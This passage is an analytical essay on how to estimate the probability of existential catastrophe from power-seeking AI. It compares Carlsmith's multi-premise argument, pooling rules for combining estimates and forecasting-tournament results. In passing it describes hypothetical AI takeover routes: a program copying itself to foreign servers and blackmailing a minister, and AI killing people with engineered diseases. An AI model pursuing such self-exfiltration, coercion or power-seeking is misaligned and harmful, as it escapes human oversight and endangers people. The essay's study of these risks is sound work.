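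Recent AI behaviour is less informative about this premise than about the others. A program's success at software or mathematics shows skill, which Grace argues is only one source of power. The share of the world's research and management that AI does, and whether people could take that work back, would be more relevant. The RAND review's proposed test, whether AI has largely taken over more than half of AI research, is useful here because it measures AI's share of the work.

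Grace's broadest objection is that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to corporations. They too pursue goals, can do far more than any individual and have aims that differ from everyone else's. They cause real harm, but hardly anyone expects them to end humanity. One can reply that the abilities and values of the people in a corporation limit what it does. Grace anticipates this reply and answers that anyone making the argument about AI must then include this difference and show how much it matters.

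Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern" and that she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Both statements are compatible with Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent and with his later 10 per cent. If Grace's objections led a reader to lower strong incentives to 50 per cent, the difficulty premise to 25 and the premise about scale to 15, while keeping Carlsmith's other figures, the estimated risk would be about 0.75 per cent, or roughly one in 130.

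### The dispute over long arguments

Many sceptics object to the argument's length before they look at any of its premises. It requires six things to be true, and each extra condition can only lower the probability that all of them are. Kahneman and Tversky found that people overlook this when they plan a building, and people may find a story of catastrophe persuasive because they make the same mistake.

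Yudkowsky thinks people often make the opposite mistake, which he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". They break an outcome into many stages, give each a moderate probability, and present the tiny product as a discovery. He sees three separate errors in this, each of which can change the estimate a great deal.

Splitting a claim into too many steps can make its estimated probability too low, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Suppose someone never goes above 90 per cent. If they judge a nearly certain claim as a whole, they give it 90 per cent. If they split it into ten parts and give each part 90 per cent, they get 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent.

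**Failing to condition on earlier steps.** Suppose three things must go wrong before a disaster, and each has a probability of 90 per cent if advanced AI is hard to control and 10 per cent if it is easy. If there is an even chance that AI is hard to control, each has a probability of 50 per cent taken alone, and multiplying these gives 12.5 per cent. But once the first has gone wrong, AI is probably hard to control, so the probability of the second rises to 82 per cent. Once the second has also gone wrong, the probability of the third rises to 89 per cent. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36.5 per cent, almost three times as high.

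An estimate that covers only one route to disaster understates the total risk if there are others. If the described route has a probability of 5 per cent, and two other independent routes have probabilities of 4 and 3 per cent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97, or about 11.5 per cent.

The usual example of the second error is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver, an election forecaster, listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him even odds at each, for an overall chance of about 2 per cent. By late March 2016 Trump had survived four. Even odds at the last two would have left him with a 25 per cent chance, while prediction markets put it at 75 per cent. The low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable, since the result surprised many people. The mistake was to assume that a candidate who had survived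 four stages would still face even odds at the fifth.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is nonetheless correct, and some outcomes do need many things to happen. Carlsmith points out that squeezing an argument into one or two premises can hide how much it assumes. Worried people can also make the opposite of the mistake Yudkowsky describes. A writer who lists ten independent routes to disaster, and is too cautious to put any of them below 5 per cent, will get a total of at least 40 per cent.

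Carlsmith's probabilities are explicitly conditional. He also restated the argument with three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 per cent. The product is about 5 per cent, as in the longer version, but he admits that he had grown used to that version, so the agreement is a weak check. Nobody can be sure that he conditioned his estimates far enough. To judge the premise about scale, he had to imagine a world where alignment had proved difficult, the warnings had failed and AI had already done $1 trillion of damage, and then ask what else he would believe in that world.

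Carlsmith accepts that he left out other routes, such as someone deploying a dangerous system by accident or building one out of curiosity, and he calls his figure a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. Nielsen describes a route in which people keep control of superintelligent software, but it helps a small group find a cheap, easily made weapon that could kill most people. He mentions the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, some of whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse and, by one historian's account, had enough sarin to kill over four million people. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss the whole danger because they find a machine takeover implausible. Precautions such as controls on laboratory equipment might block this route, and Nielsen does not estimate its probability, so it is a reason to raise Carlsmith's total by an unknown amount.

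The length of an argument is therefore a poor guide by itself. A sceptic should ask whether each premise adds a detail that could easily be otherwise, or only states something that could come about in many ways. "A program copies itself to servers abroad and blackmails a minister" is a detail, whereas "People fail to correct the problem in time" could happen in thousands of ways. Most of Carlsmith's premises are general, like the second example. People also disagree about how far to trust such reasoning at all, and this disagreement appears in studies of sceptical and worried forecasters too. Nielsen thinks much of the dispute among experts arises because they differ in how much they will accept from simplified models. He recalls that the scientists Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions about global warming because they believed different simple models, and that satisfactory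 models did not begin to appear until the 1950s and 60s.

### Typical risk and average risk

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead in another way. Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, looked for models of AI catastrophe that put a probability on every step and found eleven: Carlsmith's and ten versions of it with reviewers' own numbers. Bates then asked 42 people interested in AI risk to give a probability for each of the six steps, in a version that assumed AGI would be invented. Multiplying the average answers for each step gives 18.7 per cent.

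Bates next drew one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Each result stands for a world the respondents consider possible. The risk was below 3 per cent in about half of these worlds and 50 per cent or more in about 5 per cent. The geometric mean was 1.6 per cent.

The skew arises because one low probability makes the whole product low, however high the others are. Suppose that the three steps in the earlier example now depend on three unrelated facts, and that each step is equally likely to have a 90 per cent or a 10 per cent chance.

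| Steps with a 90% chance | Share of possible worlds | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

The average risk is 12.5 per cent, but seven worlds in eight are safer than that, and in half of them the risk is below 1 per cent. The geometric mean is 2.7 per cent.

Someone who has to act without knowing which world she is in needs the arithmetic mean. If 1,000 planets faced these odds, about 125 would suffer disaster, and a measure that removed a tenth of the risk everywhere would save 12 or 13 of them. If she used the geometric mean, she would expect 27 disasters and greatly undervalue the measure. Bates calls 1.6 per cent the best estimate of the risk, which is a mistake if "best estimate" means the probability to act on.

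The mistake comes from an analogy with the method's original use. Bates took the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it to explain why we see no aliens. The average number of civilisations in the galaxy may be large even if there are probably none, so the average misleads anyone who wants to know whether we are alone. With AI, the product is already the probability of the event in question, and averaging it over the possible worlds gives the probability a person should hold.

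The spread matters when people can find out more before they commit. Bates suggests preparing one strategy for a low-risk world and another for a high-risk one, and spending much more on finding out which we live in. In the survey, the question that best distinguished the two was whether people could contain an AI that had begun to seek power. A government might reasonably refuse to give up much economic growth if the risk were 1 per cent but accept a large sacrifice if it were 70 per cent, so research that could tell the two apart might be worth more than either policy.

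The random draws also assume that the steps are unrelated, and Bates admits that the method breaks down if they are not. A draw can combine an optimist's answer about alignment with a pessimist's answer about containment, although people who are pessimistic about one may well be pessimistic about the other. When a single fact decides all three steps, as in the example about conditioning, the average rises from 12.5 to 36.5 per cent and half of the worlds are very dangerous. When asked directly for the overall risk, the survey's respondents gave an average of 23.2 per cent.

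### What causal reasoning can support

Yudkowsky had reservations about putting numbers on arguments like this one. His essay on the weak inside view, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, deals with cases where the underlying causes change, so neither precise calculation nor the record of past cases is reliable. He thinks that in such cases a forecaster can only reason through the causes and draw loose conclusions where nearly all the support is on one side.

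He applies this to the steady improvement of computer chips. Human engineers produced that trend, and all the data come from brains running at the same speed. If minds running a million times faster did the engineering, he would confidently predict faster progress, but not a new doubling time or even that growth would still follow a smooth curve.

Hanson replied that he put the chance of his own growth trend breaking at between a quarter and a half, so a break would not surprise him much. He then asked for the analysis behind Yudkowsky's more specific expectation, that one AI might suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson said that he gave this a probability of less than 1 per cent and that Yudkowsky gave it more than 10. His request was fair, because the method allows loose conclusions such as "progress would speed up", but a probability above 10 per cent for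 one particular scenario needs further support.

Several parts of Carlsmith's argument meet Yudkowsky's standard. Power is useful for most goals, good behaviour in a test does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards, and people find it harder to correct a system that can predict what they will notice. Nearly everything we know about planning and testing supports these claims. Nothing comparable supports choosing 40 per cent rather than 20 per cent as the probability that alignment is difficult, and Carlsmith asks readers not to put much weight on his numbers.

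The qualitative claims still limit how low a sceptic's estimate can reasonably be. To reach a total of one in a million, a sceptic would have to give the six premises about 10 per cent each on average, including the premise that companies will have strong incentives to build AI that plans. Such loose causal reasoning is enough to rule out one in a million, but not to decide between 1 per cent and 10 per cent.

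## Combining the two views into one probability

Someone who sees merit in both methods has to combine two estimates into one. Suppose a reader studies the record of earlier technologies and estimates a 0.1 per cent chance that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe this century. She then works through the causal argument and gets 20 per cent. She trusts the outside-view estimate much more, so she gives it 90 per cent of the weight and the inside-view estimate 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but people in this dispute often disagree by as much. Her combined estimate could be about one in 50 or about one in 600, depending on the rule she uses.

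### Updating a base rate

The procedure closest to Kahneman's advice is to start from the base rate and adjust it for the particulars of the case. A probability of 0.1 per cent is odds of 1 to 999, and Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio for whatever the forecaster has learned. To reach 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, she needs a ratio of about 250, which means believing that the facts behind the causal argument are about 250 times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. That is a lot to claim for reasoning about software nobody has built. With a ratio of 10, she ends up at about 1 per cent.

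This method is the right one when the case belongs in the class and differs from the other members in ways she can weigh. It works less well when she doubts that the case belongs there. If superintelligence is a different kind of thing from earlier inventions, as worried people argue, the 0.1 per cent was not a sensible starting point. Averaging lets her allow for that possibility.

### Two kinds of average

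Forecasters call the combining of several probabilities for one event pooling. The simplest rule is the weighted arithmetic mean:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%

The alternative is the weighted geometric mean of the odds. She converts each probability to odds, raises the odds to the power of their weight, and multiplies:

(1/999)^0.9 × (1/4)^0.1 ≈ 0.00174

Converted back to a probability, that is about 0.17 per cent, a twelfth of the arithmetic result. Multiplying the base-rate odds by the tenth root of 250, about 1.7, gives the same answer. Under this rule, an argument with a weight of 10 per cent hardly moves the estimate from the base rate.

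| Weight on the inside model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.17% |
| 30% | 6.1% | 0.52% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.6% |

The last row is roughly where someone would start who agreed with Hanson that the two views have comparable value.

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. This is the correct rule if one of the models is roughly right and she doesn't know which, because each weight is then the probability that its model is right. Of 1,000 worlds that look like hers, the outside model would be right in 900, and about one of those would have a catastrophe. The inside model would be right in the other 100, and 20 of those would have one. About 96 per cent of the risk therefore comes from the inside model, which she trusts less.

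The post also shows that the geometric rule can break the laws of probability. Three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent. The geometric rule gives every outcome about 32.5 per cent, so the three add up to less than 100 per cent. One commenter suggested rescaling them to a third each. The post's author replied that the probability of an outcome would then depend on whether anybody had asked about the other two.

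The best argument for the geometric rule is that the arithmetic mean barely changes when a low estimate becomes much lower. If the outside model gave 0.001 per cent instead of 0.1, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 2.1 to 2.0 per cent, but the geometric mean would fall from 0.17 to about 0.003. That sensitivity is useful if the low figure comes from someone with strong evidence. Another commenter simulated experts who follow the same stream of information but stop at different times. Those who follow it longest tend to give the most extreme forecasts and also know the most, so averaging the logarithms of the odds (which is the geometric rule) did better than averaging the probabilities. But an extreme figure given carelessly affects the result just as much, and a single estimate of zero makes the whole result zero.

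She also can't tell from the numbers alone which rule to use. Suppose nine people out of ten put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make a ticket look like a bargain. Suppose instead the question is whether a person will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine people calculate one in 100 million from the length of the sequence, and the tenth says one in ten after looking it up and finding it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19. The estimates are the same in both cases, but the tenth person is foolish about the lottery and is the only one informed about the virus.

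The arithmetic mean is easier to defend for the AI example. The two models are alternatives, because they make conflicting assumptions about whether superintelligence resembles earlier technologies, and the 0.1 per cent comes from a class that contains no close match. That figure is low because the class contains no catastrophes, which is a much weaker reason than having examined superintelligence and found it safe. The geometric mean would be more reasonable if the two numbers were the final judgments of two well-informed people who had considered each other's arguments.

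Someone who uses the arithmetic mean has to change the weights as well as the estimates when new evidence arrives. Suppose she learns something that is three times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, and both models agree on that ratio. The outside estimate rises to 0.3 per cent and the inside estimate to 43 per cent. With the old weights, the average is 4.6 per cent. But the inside model gave this evidence a higher probability than the outside model did, so its weight should rise from 10 to about 13 per cent, which makes the average 6.0 per cent. With the geometric mean, the weights can stay the same, because the combined odds triple.

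### Limiting the influence of any one argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distrusts any procedure in which one large number can decide the outcome. His *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) describes two ways of making a decision. In sequence thinking, a person breaks the decision into questions, makes a best guess on each, and accepts whatever the guesses together imply. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the decision from several perspectives and weighs each one's recommendation by how robust that perspective is. By robustness, Karnofsky means roughly the odds that a view would stay the same if he learned more.

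His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to help people settle space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar and then applies discounts. The vaccine charity's estimate is halved for weak evidence and halved again for doubts about competence. The space charity's estimate is cut by 95 per cent because the calculation is speculative, then by 75 per cent for doubts about competence, by 80 per cent because experts prefer the other charity, and by 95 per cent because charities of its type have a worse record, which leaves one part in 8,000. The sequence thinker still prefers the space charity if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, and a calculation that includes all the people who might live in space can easily produce such a figure. The cluster thinker counts that calculation as one uncertain point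 in the space charity's favour and prefers the vaccine charity, which has several more reliable points in its favour.

Karnofsky says that cluster thinking "sandboxes" uncertain arguments, limiting what they can do to a decision however extreme their conclusions. He gives several reasons for this:

- One missing or badly estimated step can ruin a long calculation. Hanson once gave ten conditions for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) to be worthwhile, each with a probability of 50 to 80 per cent. If the true figure for just one of them were one in 100,000, the result would be worthless.
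- Successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and don't let any of them dominate. If one component differed from the rest by a factor of ten billion, the likely cause would be a coding error.
- Someone who is drunk and has a clever argument for jumping off a roof should not try to correct the argument, because they would be correcting it with the same impaired judgment. They should have a limit in place that no argument can override.

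But he also thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because people can inspect and criticise an explicit chain of reasoning, and because new ideas tend to come from following such a chain beyond conventional limits. He admits that he first resisted several ideas he now considers extremely important, including the views on global catastrophic risks held by people focused on the long-term future. He had taken these ideas for naive chains of logic, but later found that their supporters had researched them more thoroughly than he had thought.

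Cluster thinking does not give the reader in the example a probability. Karnofsky claims that it leads to better decisions, not to correct beliefs, and he says that it does not turn speculative probabilities into very low ones. The reader could adapt the idea by capping how far any one uncertain argument may move her odds. With a cap of ten, the causal argument raises her estimate from 0.1 to about 1 per cent, whether the argument alone implies 20 per cent or 90. Weaker considerations can then move the estimate too. If she thinks the worry among leading researchers doubles the odds and the record of failed alarms halves them, these effects cancel and she stays at about 1 per cent.

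The cap protects her against a persuasive mistake, but it would also limit the influence of a sound argument. The method includes no rule for choosing ten over three or a hundred. She also has to make sure that her perspectives are separate. Conventional wisdom, the opinions of most experts and the record of earlier technologies could look like three separate reasons to doubt the danger, when the first two are largely based on the third. Karnofsky advises someone whose argument has been sandboxed to make it more robust, for example by testing its assumptions or finding a different kind of argument for the same conclusion, because showing that it has no obvious flaw isn't enough.

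### When the argument for a low number may be wrong

Suppose a report concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Its authors may have made a mistake. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

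P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

In their example, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The second half of the formula then contributes one in a million, and the report's estimate of one in a billion adds very little to that. If the catastrophe did occur, by far the most likely explanation would be that the report's argument was flawed.

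A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Errors also occur where the stakes are high and the science is good. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 that American weapons designers expected, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

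A safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States shows the problem most clearly. Physicists had put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion for each year of operation, partly because similar natural collisions had not destroyed any planets or stars we can see. Their argument had about thirty steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance that something was wrong, over a million times the estimate. The argument did contain an error, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after the collider had run for five years. The Earth's own survival was poor evidence of safety, since nobody would be here to observe the alternative. Their corrected bound was lower still, at less than one in a trillion a year.

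*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at Oxford, mentioned even smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰, of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Such an estimate depends on the argument behind it being sound. If the argument had only a one in a billion chance of being flawed, and a flaw would bring only a one in a billion chance of disaster, the total would be 10⁻¹⁸. That is still negligible, but it is 10²² times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

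The collider case also shows why the formula needs a defensible value for P(X|not A). The safety argument had a flaw, but the flaw did not make the collider any more dangerous. Most mistakes in an argument for a true conclusion leave the conclusion true. Ord and colleagues call P(X|not A) the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and say that few people would dispute how little we know about it. A critic who shows that an argument for safety may be unsound therefore still needs to estimate how likely a catastrophe would be if it were.

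The reader's arithmetic mean is a case of this formula. If A is the claim that the comparison with earlier technologies is sound, she gave A a 90 per cent chance of being true and assumed a 20 per cent risk if it is false. Her answer depends heavily on that 20 per cent.

| Risk if the comparison is unsound | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 5.1% |

She cannot use 20 per cent merely because the inside model produced it, since the causal argument could be wrong even if superintelligence is quite unlike earlier technologies. If she thinks there is an even chance that the argument is wrong in that case, and puts the risk at 1 per cent if it is, her figure for an unsound comparison drops from 20 to 10.5 per cent, and the overall risk is 1.1 per cent.

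Doubt about an argument also lowers very high estimates. If an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent, but there is a one in five chance that it is flawed and the risk is 5 per cent if it is, the overall estimate should be about 80 per cent. An error in the argument usually makes less difference to estimates in the middle. This is one reason the formula is a bigger problem for a careful sceptic with a very low estimate than for someone who says 5 per cent.

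A second, independent argument can reduce the doubt. If two arguments for safety each have a one in 100 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. The study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three such arguments: any black holes would evaporate, any that didn't would probably be harmless for another reason, and the survival of very dense stars ruled out fast-growing ones in any case. Arguments that superintelligence will be safe are seldom so independent, because many assume that people will notice a problem in time to correct it.

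### Whether uncertainty sets a floor

Some people go further and say nobody should put a risk like this below about 1 per cent, since anyone's reasoning about something so new could be wrong. The newsletter essay *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues against this view. The chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and with 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. The essay argues that large systems, even complicated ones, often have thresholds. In a big random network, for instance, the probability that some route visits every point exactly once jumps from nearly zero to nearly one within a narrow range. The essay also appeals to history, in which every scientific and industrial revolution ran into diminishing returns well before producing anything like superintelligence.

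Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, has answered arguments of this kind by distinguishing the system from the person reasoning about it. He argues that a single mistaken belief can make the calculation wrong, however many coins there are. The essay quotes him as saying that he is a firm atheist, but would not put the chance of changing his mind after long deliberation anywhere near 10⁻²⁰. The essay replies that a well-supported pattern should stand until someone produces contrary evidence or identifies a definite flaw in the method.

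The coin example supports Nanda better than it supports the essay. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that somebody has swapped in two-headed coins, the probability of 40 heads is about one in 1,000, and one in a trillion no longer matters. People don't need to find a particular flaw before they allow for one. The physicists at Brookhaven could have known from the general rate of error that their argument might be faulty, years before anyone found the fault. The thresholds don't help a sceptic either, because a probability near a threshold may go to one as easily as to zero. The historical pattern is a better argument, although it concerns whether superintelligence will arrive, not how dangerous it would be.

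However, the essay is right that a general floor of 1 per cent cannot work. It would give every ticket in a ten-million-ticket lottery at least a 1 per cent chance of winning. A floor also depends on the unit of time. A risk of at least 1 per cent every year is at least 63 per cent over a century, whereas a floor of 1 per cent for the century allows an annual risk of about 0.01 per cent. One reader who commented on the essay suspected the same problem in his own thinking. He was reluctant to give zero to any of several disaster scenarios, and when he added them up he got a low but noticeable risk. He wondered whether he had good arguments for each scenario or only disliked writing down zero.

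So the lower limit varies by case: it is the chance that the argument for safety fails, multiplied by the risk if it does. If the reader thinks there is a one in 20 chance that her comparison with earlier technologies is mistaken, and a 2 per cent risk if it is, her estimate cannot go below 0.1 per cent. She could defend one in a million by putting both figures at one in 1,000, but she would need a reason for each. Someone who has checked a coin or runs a lottery has such a reason. Ord and colleagues say the same of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't end the world, but nobody knows of a mechanism by which it could, so not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world and the two risks cancel. People have described a mechanism for superintelligence, so its risk does not cancel this way, though that mechanism may still be very unlikely.

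### Arguing from ignorance

Scott Alexander named a related mistake in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The safe uncertainty fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is so uncertain that nobody can predict anything about it. He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, that existential risk from AI is "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and that we should go ahead with AI.

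Alexander looked for a stronger version of the argument and found three, but none satisfied him. He tested them on a hypothetical case in which an alien starship a hundred miles long is approaching Earth.

Cowen might mean that the base rate is very low because things rarely kill all of humanity. But nobody has a base rate for alien starships, and the base rate for AI again depends on the reference class. By Alexander's count, none of a hundred major inventions wiped out humanity, but more intelligent human species replaced their predecessors about a dozen times.

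He might instead mean that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. The aliens could be scientists, missionaries or traders, but listing more possibilities would not make the ship any less dangerous.

Or he might think that an unproven danger should be given a probability of zero. Alexander compares this with early statements that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, which were made before anyone had done the studies that could have provided it.

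Cowen makes a better argument than any of these. He says that destruction is easier to describe than a future in which things hold together, so people who keep thinking about AI will talk themselves into pessimism. That is a good reason to give detailed stories of catastrophe less weight. But the reader in the example gave her inside model only 10 per cent of the weight and still ended up with a risk of 2 per cent. To conclude that "it'll be fine", Cowen would have to show that the weight should be close to zero, or that the risk is small even if the stories are partly right.

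The opposite fallacy is to infer danger from ignorance. Someone who argues that the risk must be substantial because nobody understands superintelligence has no more evidence than Cowen. Alexander comes close to this when he says that a person with total uncertainty about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it 50 per cent. This works for a meaningless sentence, but applying it separately to the claims that AI will kill everyone, that it will enslave everyone and that it will make everyone rich would give three mutually exclusive outcomes a total probability of 150 per cent. Alexander did not use this rule to get his own 33 per cent for extinction, which he says he reached by thinking about the question for a long time. He also says that anyone who departs from 50 per cent needs to make a specific case, and this applies to people at 33 per cent as much as to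 people at 1 per cent.

### Counting each piece of evidence once

All of these methods give the wrong answer if they count the same evidence twice. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which an event starts at 50 per cent and two experts each lower it to 25. If their evidence is independent, each expert's evidence counts 3 to 1 against the event, and together they make the odds 9 to 1 against, a probability of 10 per cent. If both read the same study, the answer stays at 25 per cent. With independent evidence, the starting point also matters. If it had been 10 per cent and both experts had raised it to 25, the combined answer would be 50 per cent.

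Evidence about AI overlaps in less obvious ways. Carlsmith's 5 per cent, for example, already allows for some outside-view doubts, so a reader who gives it less weight because of those doubts is counting them twice. Someone who finds the causal argument convincing, and then raises her estimate again because many researchers are worried, may also be counting twice if that argument is what worried them. Once she has judged the argument for herself, their worry adds much less evidence.

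A reader who wants to combine the two views could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the event and the date, and convert every estimate to them. If the inside model's 20 per cent assumes that superintelligence arrives, and there is a 50 per cent chance of that this century, the figure to use is 10 per cent. The average in the example then falls from 2.1 to 1.1 per cent.
2. Take a base rate from at least two reference classes, chosen before looking at their outcomes. Adjust each for particulars that the class ignores, and treat facts with a common cause as one fact.
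3. Work through the causal argument without correcting for the failure of past predictions or for how strange the conclusion sounds. Those doubts belong in the weights.
4. Give each model a weight equal to the chance that it is the right one, and keep some for the possibility that none of them is. If she moves a tenth of the weight from the outside model to "neither", with a risk of 2 per cent, the average rises only from 2.1 to 2.3 per cent.
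5. Take the arithmetic mean if the models are rivals. If they are the considered judgments of informed people, calculate the geometric mean of the odds as well and report both.
6. If the result is very low, multiply the chance that the argument for it is unsound by the risk in that case. The estimate should not be lower than the product.
7. Change the weights and see what happens. In the example, a weight on the inside model of anywhere from 1 to 30 per cent gives a risk of between 0.3 and 6 per cent, and she should report that range along with the 2 per cent.

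## What forecasting studies show about the two methods

A reader who combines an inside view with an outside view usually takes both estimates from other people. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the LEAP surveys, has asked sceptical and worried forecasters the same questions, scored some of their answers and tried to find out why they disagree. The sceptics in these studies are mostly superforecasters, whose track records come from political and economic questions that usually resolved within two years. The worried participants are mostly specialists in AI or existential risk.

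### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including 32 AI specialists. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI risk questions.

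Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments before settling their answers. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

The table gives the median forecasts for AI. "Catastrophe" means that AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that it reduces the population below 5,000.

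| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 200 times the superforecasters' estimate for 2030 and about eight times for 2100. The teams disagreed mainly about whether advanced AI would arrive by those dates and whether it would have a practical way to kill everyone. Doubters argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that an AI could use many means, from engineered diseases to attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

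Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or has changed the world just as profoundly. The superforecasters who answered had given extinction from AI by 2100 a median probability of 0.225 per cent, and on this assumption their median for extinction was 1 per cent. The AI experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent, so it went from about nine times the superforecasters' figure to six times. For extinction by 2200, the conditional medians were 3 per cent for the superforecasters and 7 per cent for the experts. The survey question did not limit the cause to AI, so these conditional figures may include some risk from other causes.

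Despite their low estimates, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share, as did the other group, when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks. The superforecasters also thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, but only half as likely to cause a catastrophe.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their opinions, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts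 of AI risk would be. The overestimate does suggest that worried participants misjudged other people's views. The extreme forecasts are weaker evidence of bias, because anyone who expects the danger to come with superintelligence should forecast low risk for the next two years and high risk for 2100.

### Results after three years

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, and their typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

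The two groups differed more on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
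| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had predicted 2035 and the experts 2030.

On each of the four results, the experts gave between two and four times as much probability to what happened as the other forecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that would be correct only if the results were independent. All four depend heavily on AI models having improved faster than most people expected, so a ratio of two or three to one is more reasonable. The results support the experts' view of how fast AI would progress, but have much less bearing on their view of how dangerous it would be.

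Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The machines removed 0.01 million. Experts also predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. In both fields, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. The AI experts' better record may therefore come partly from a tendency among experts to expect a lot from new technology, as well as from their knowledge of the subject.

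Individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple algorithms, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have beaten the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

Both rules' success is the accuracy study's best evidence for the outside view in its loose sense, because neither uses information about causes. However, the institute explains that they did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would also never predict an extinction.

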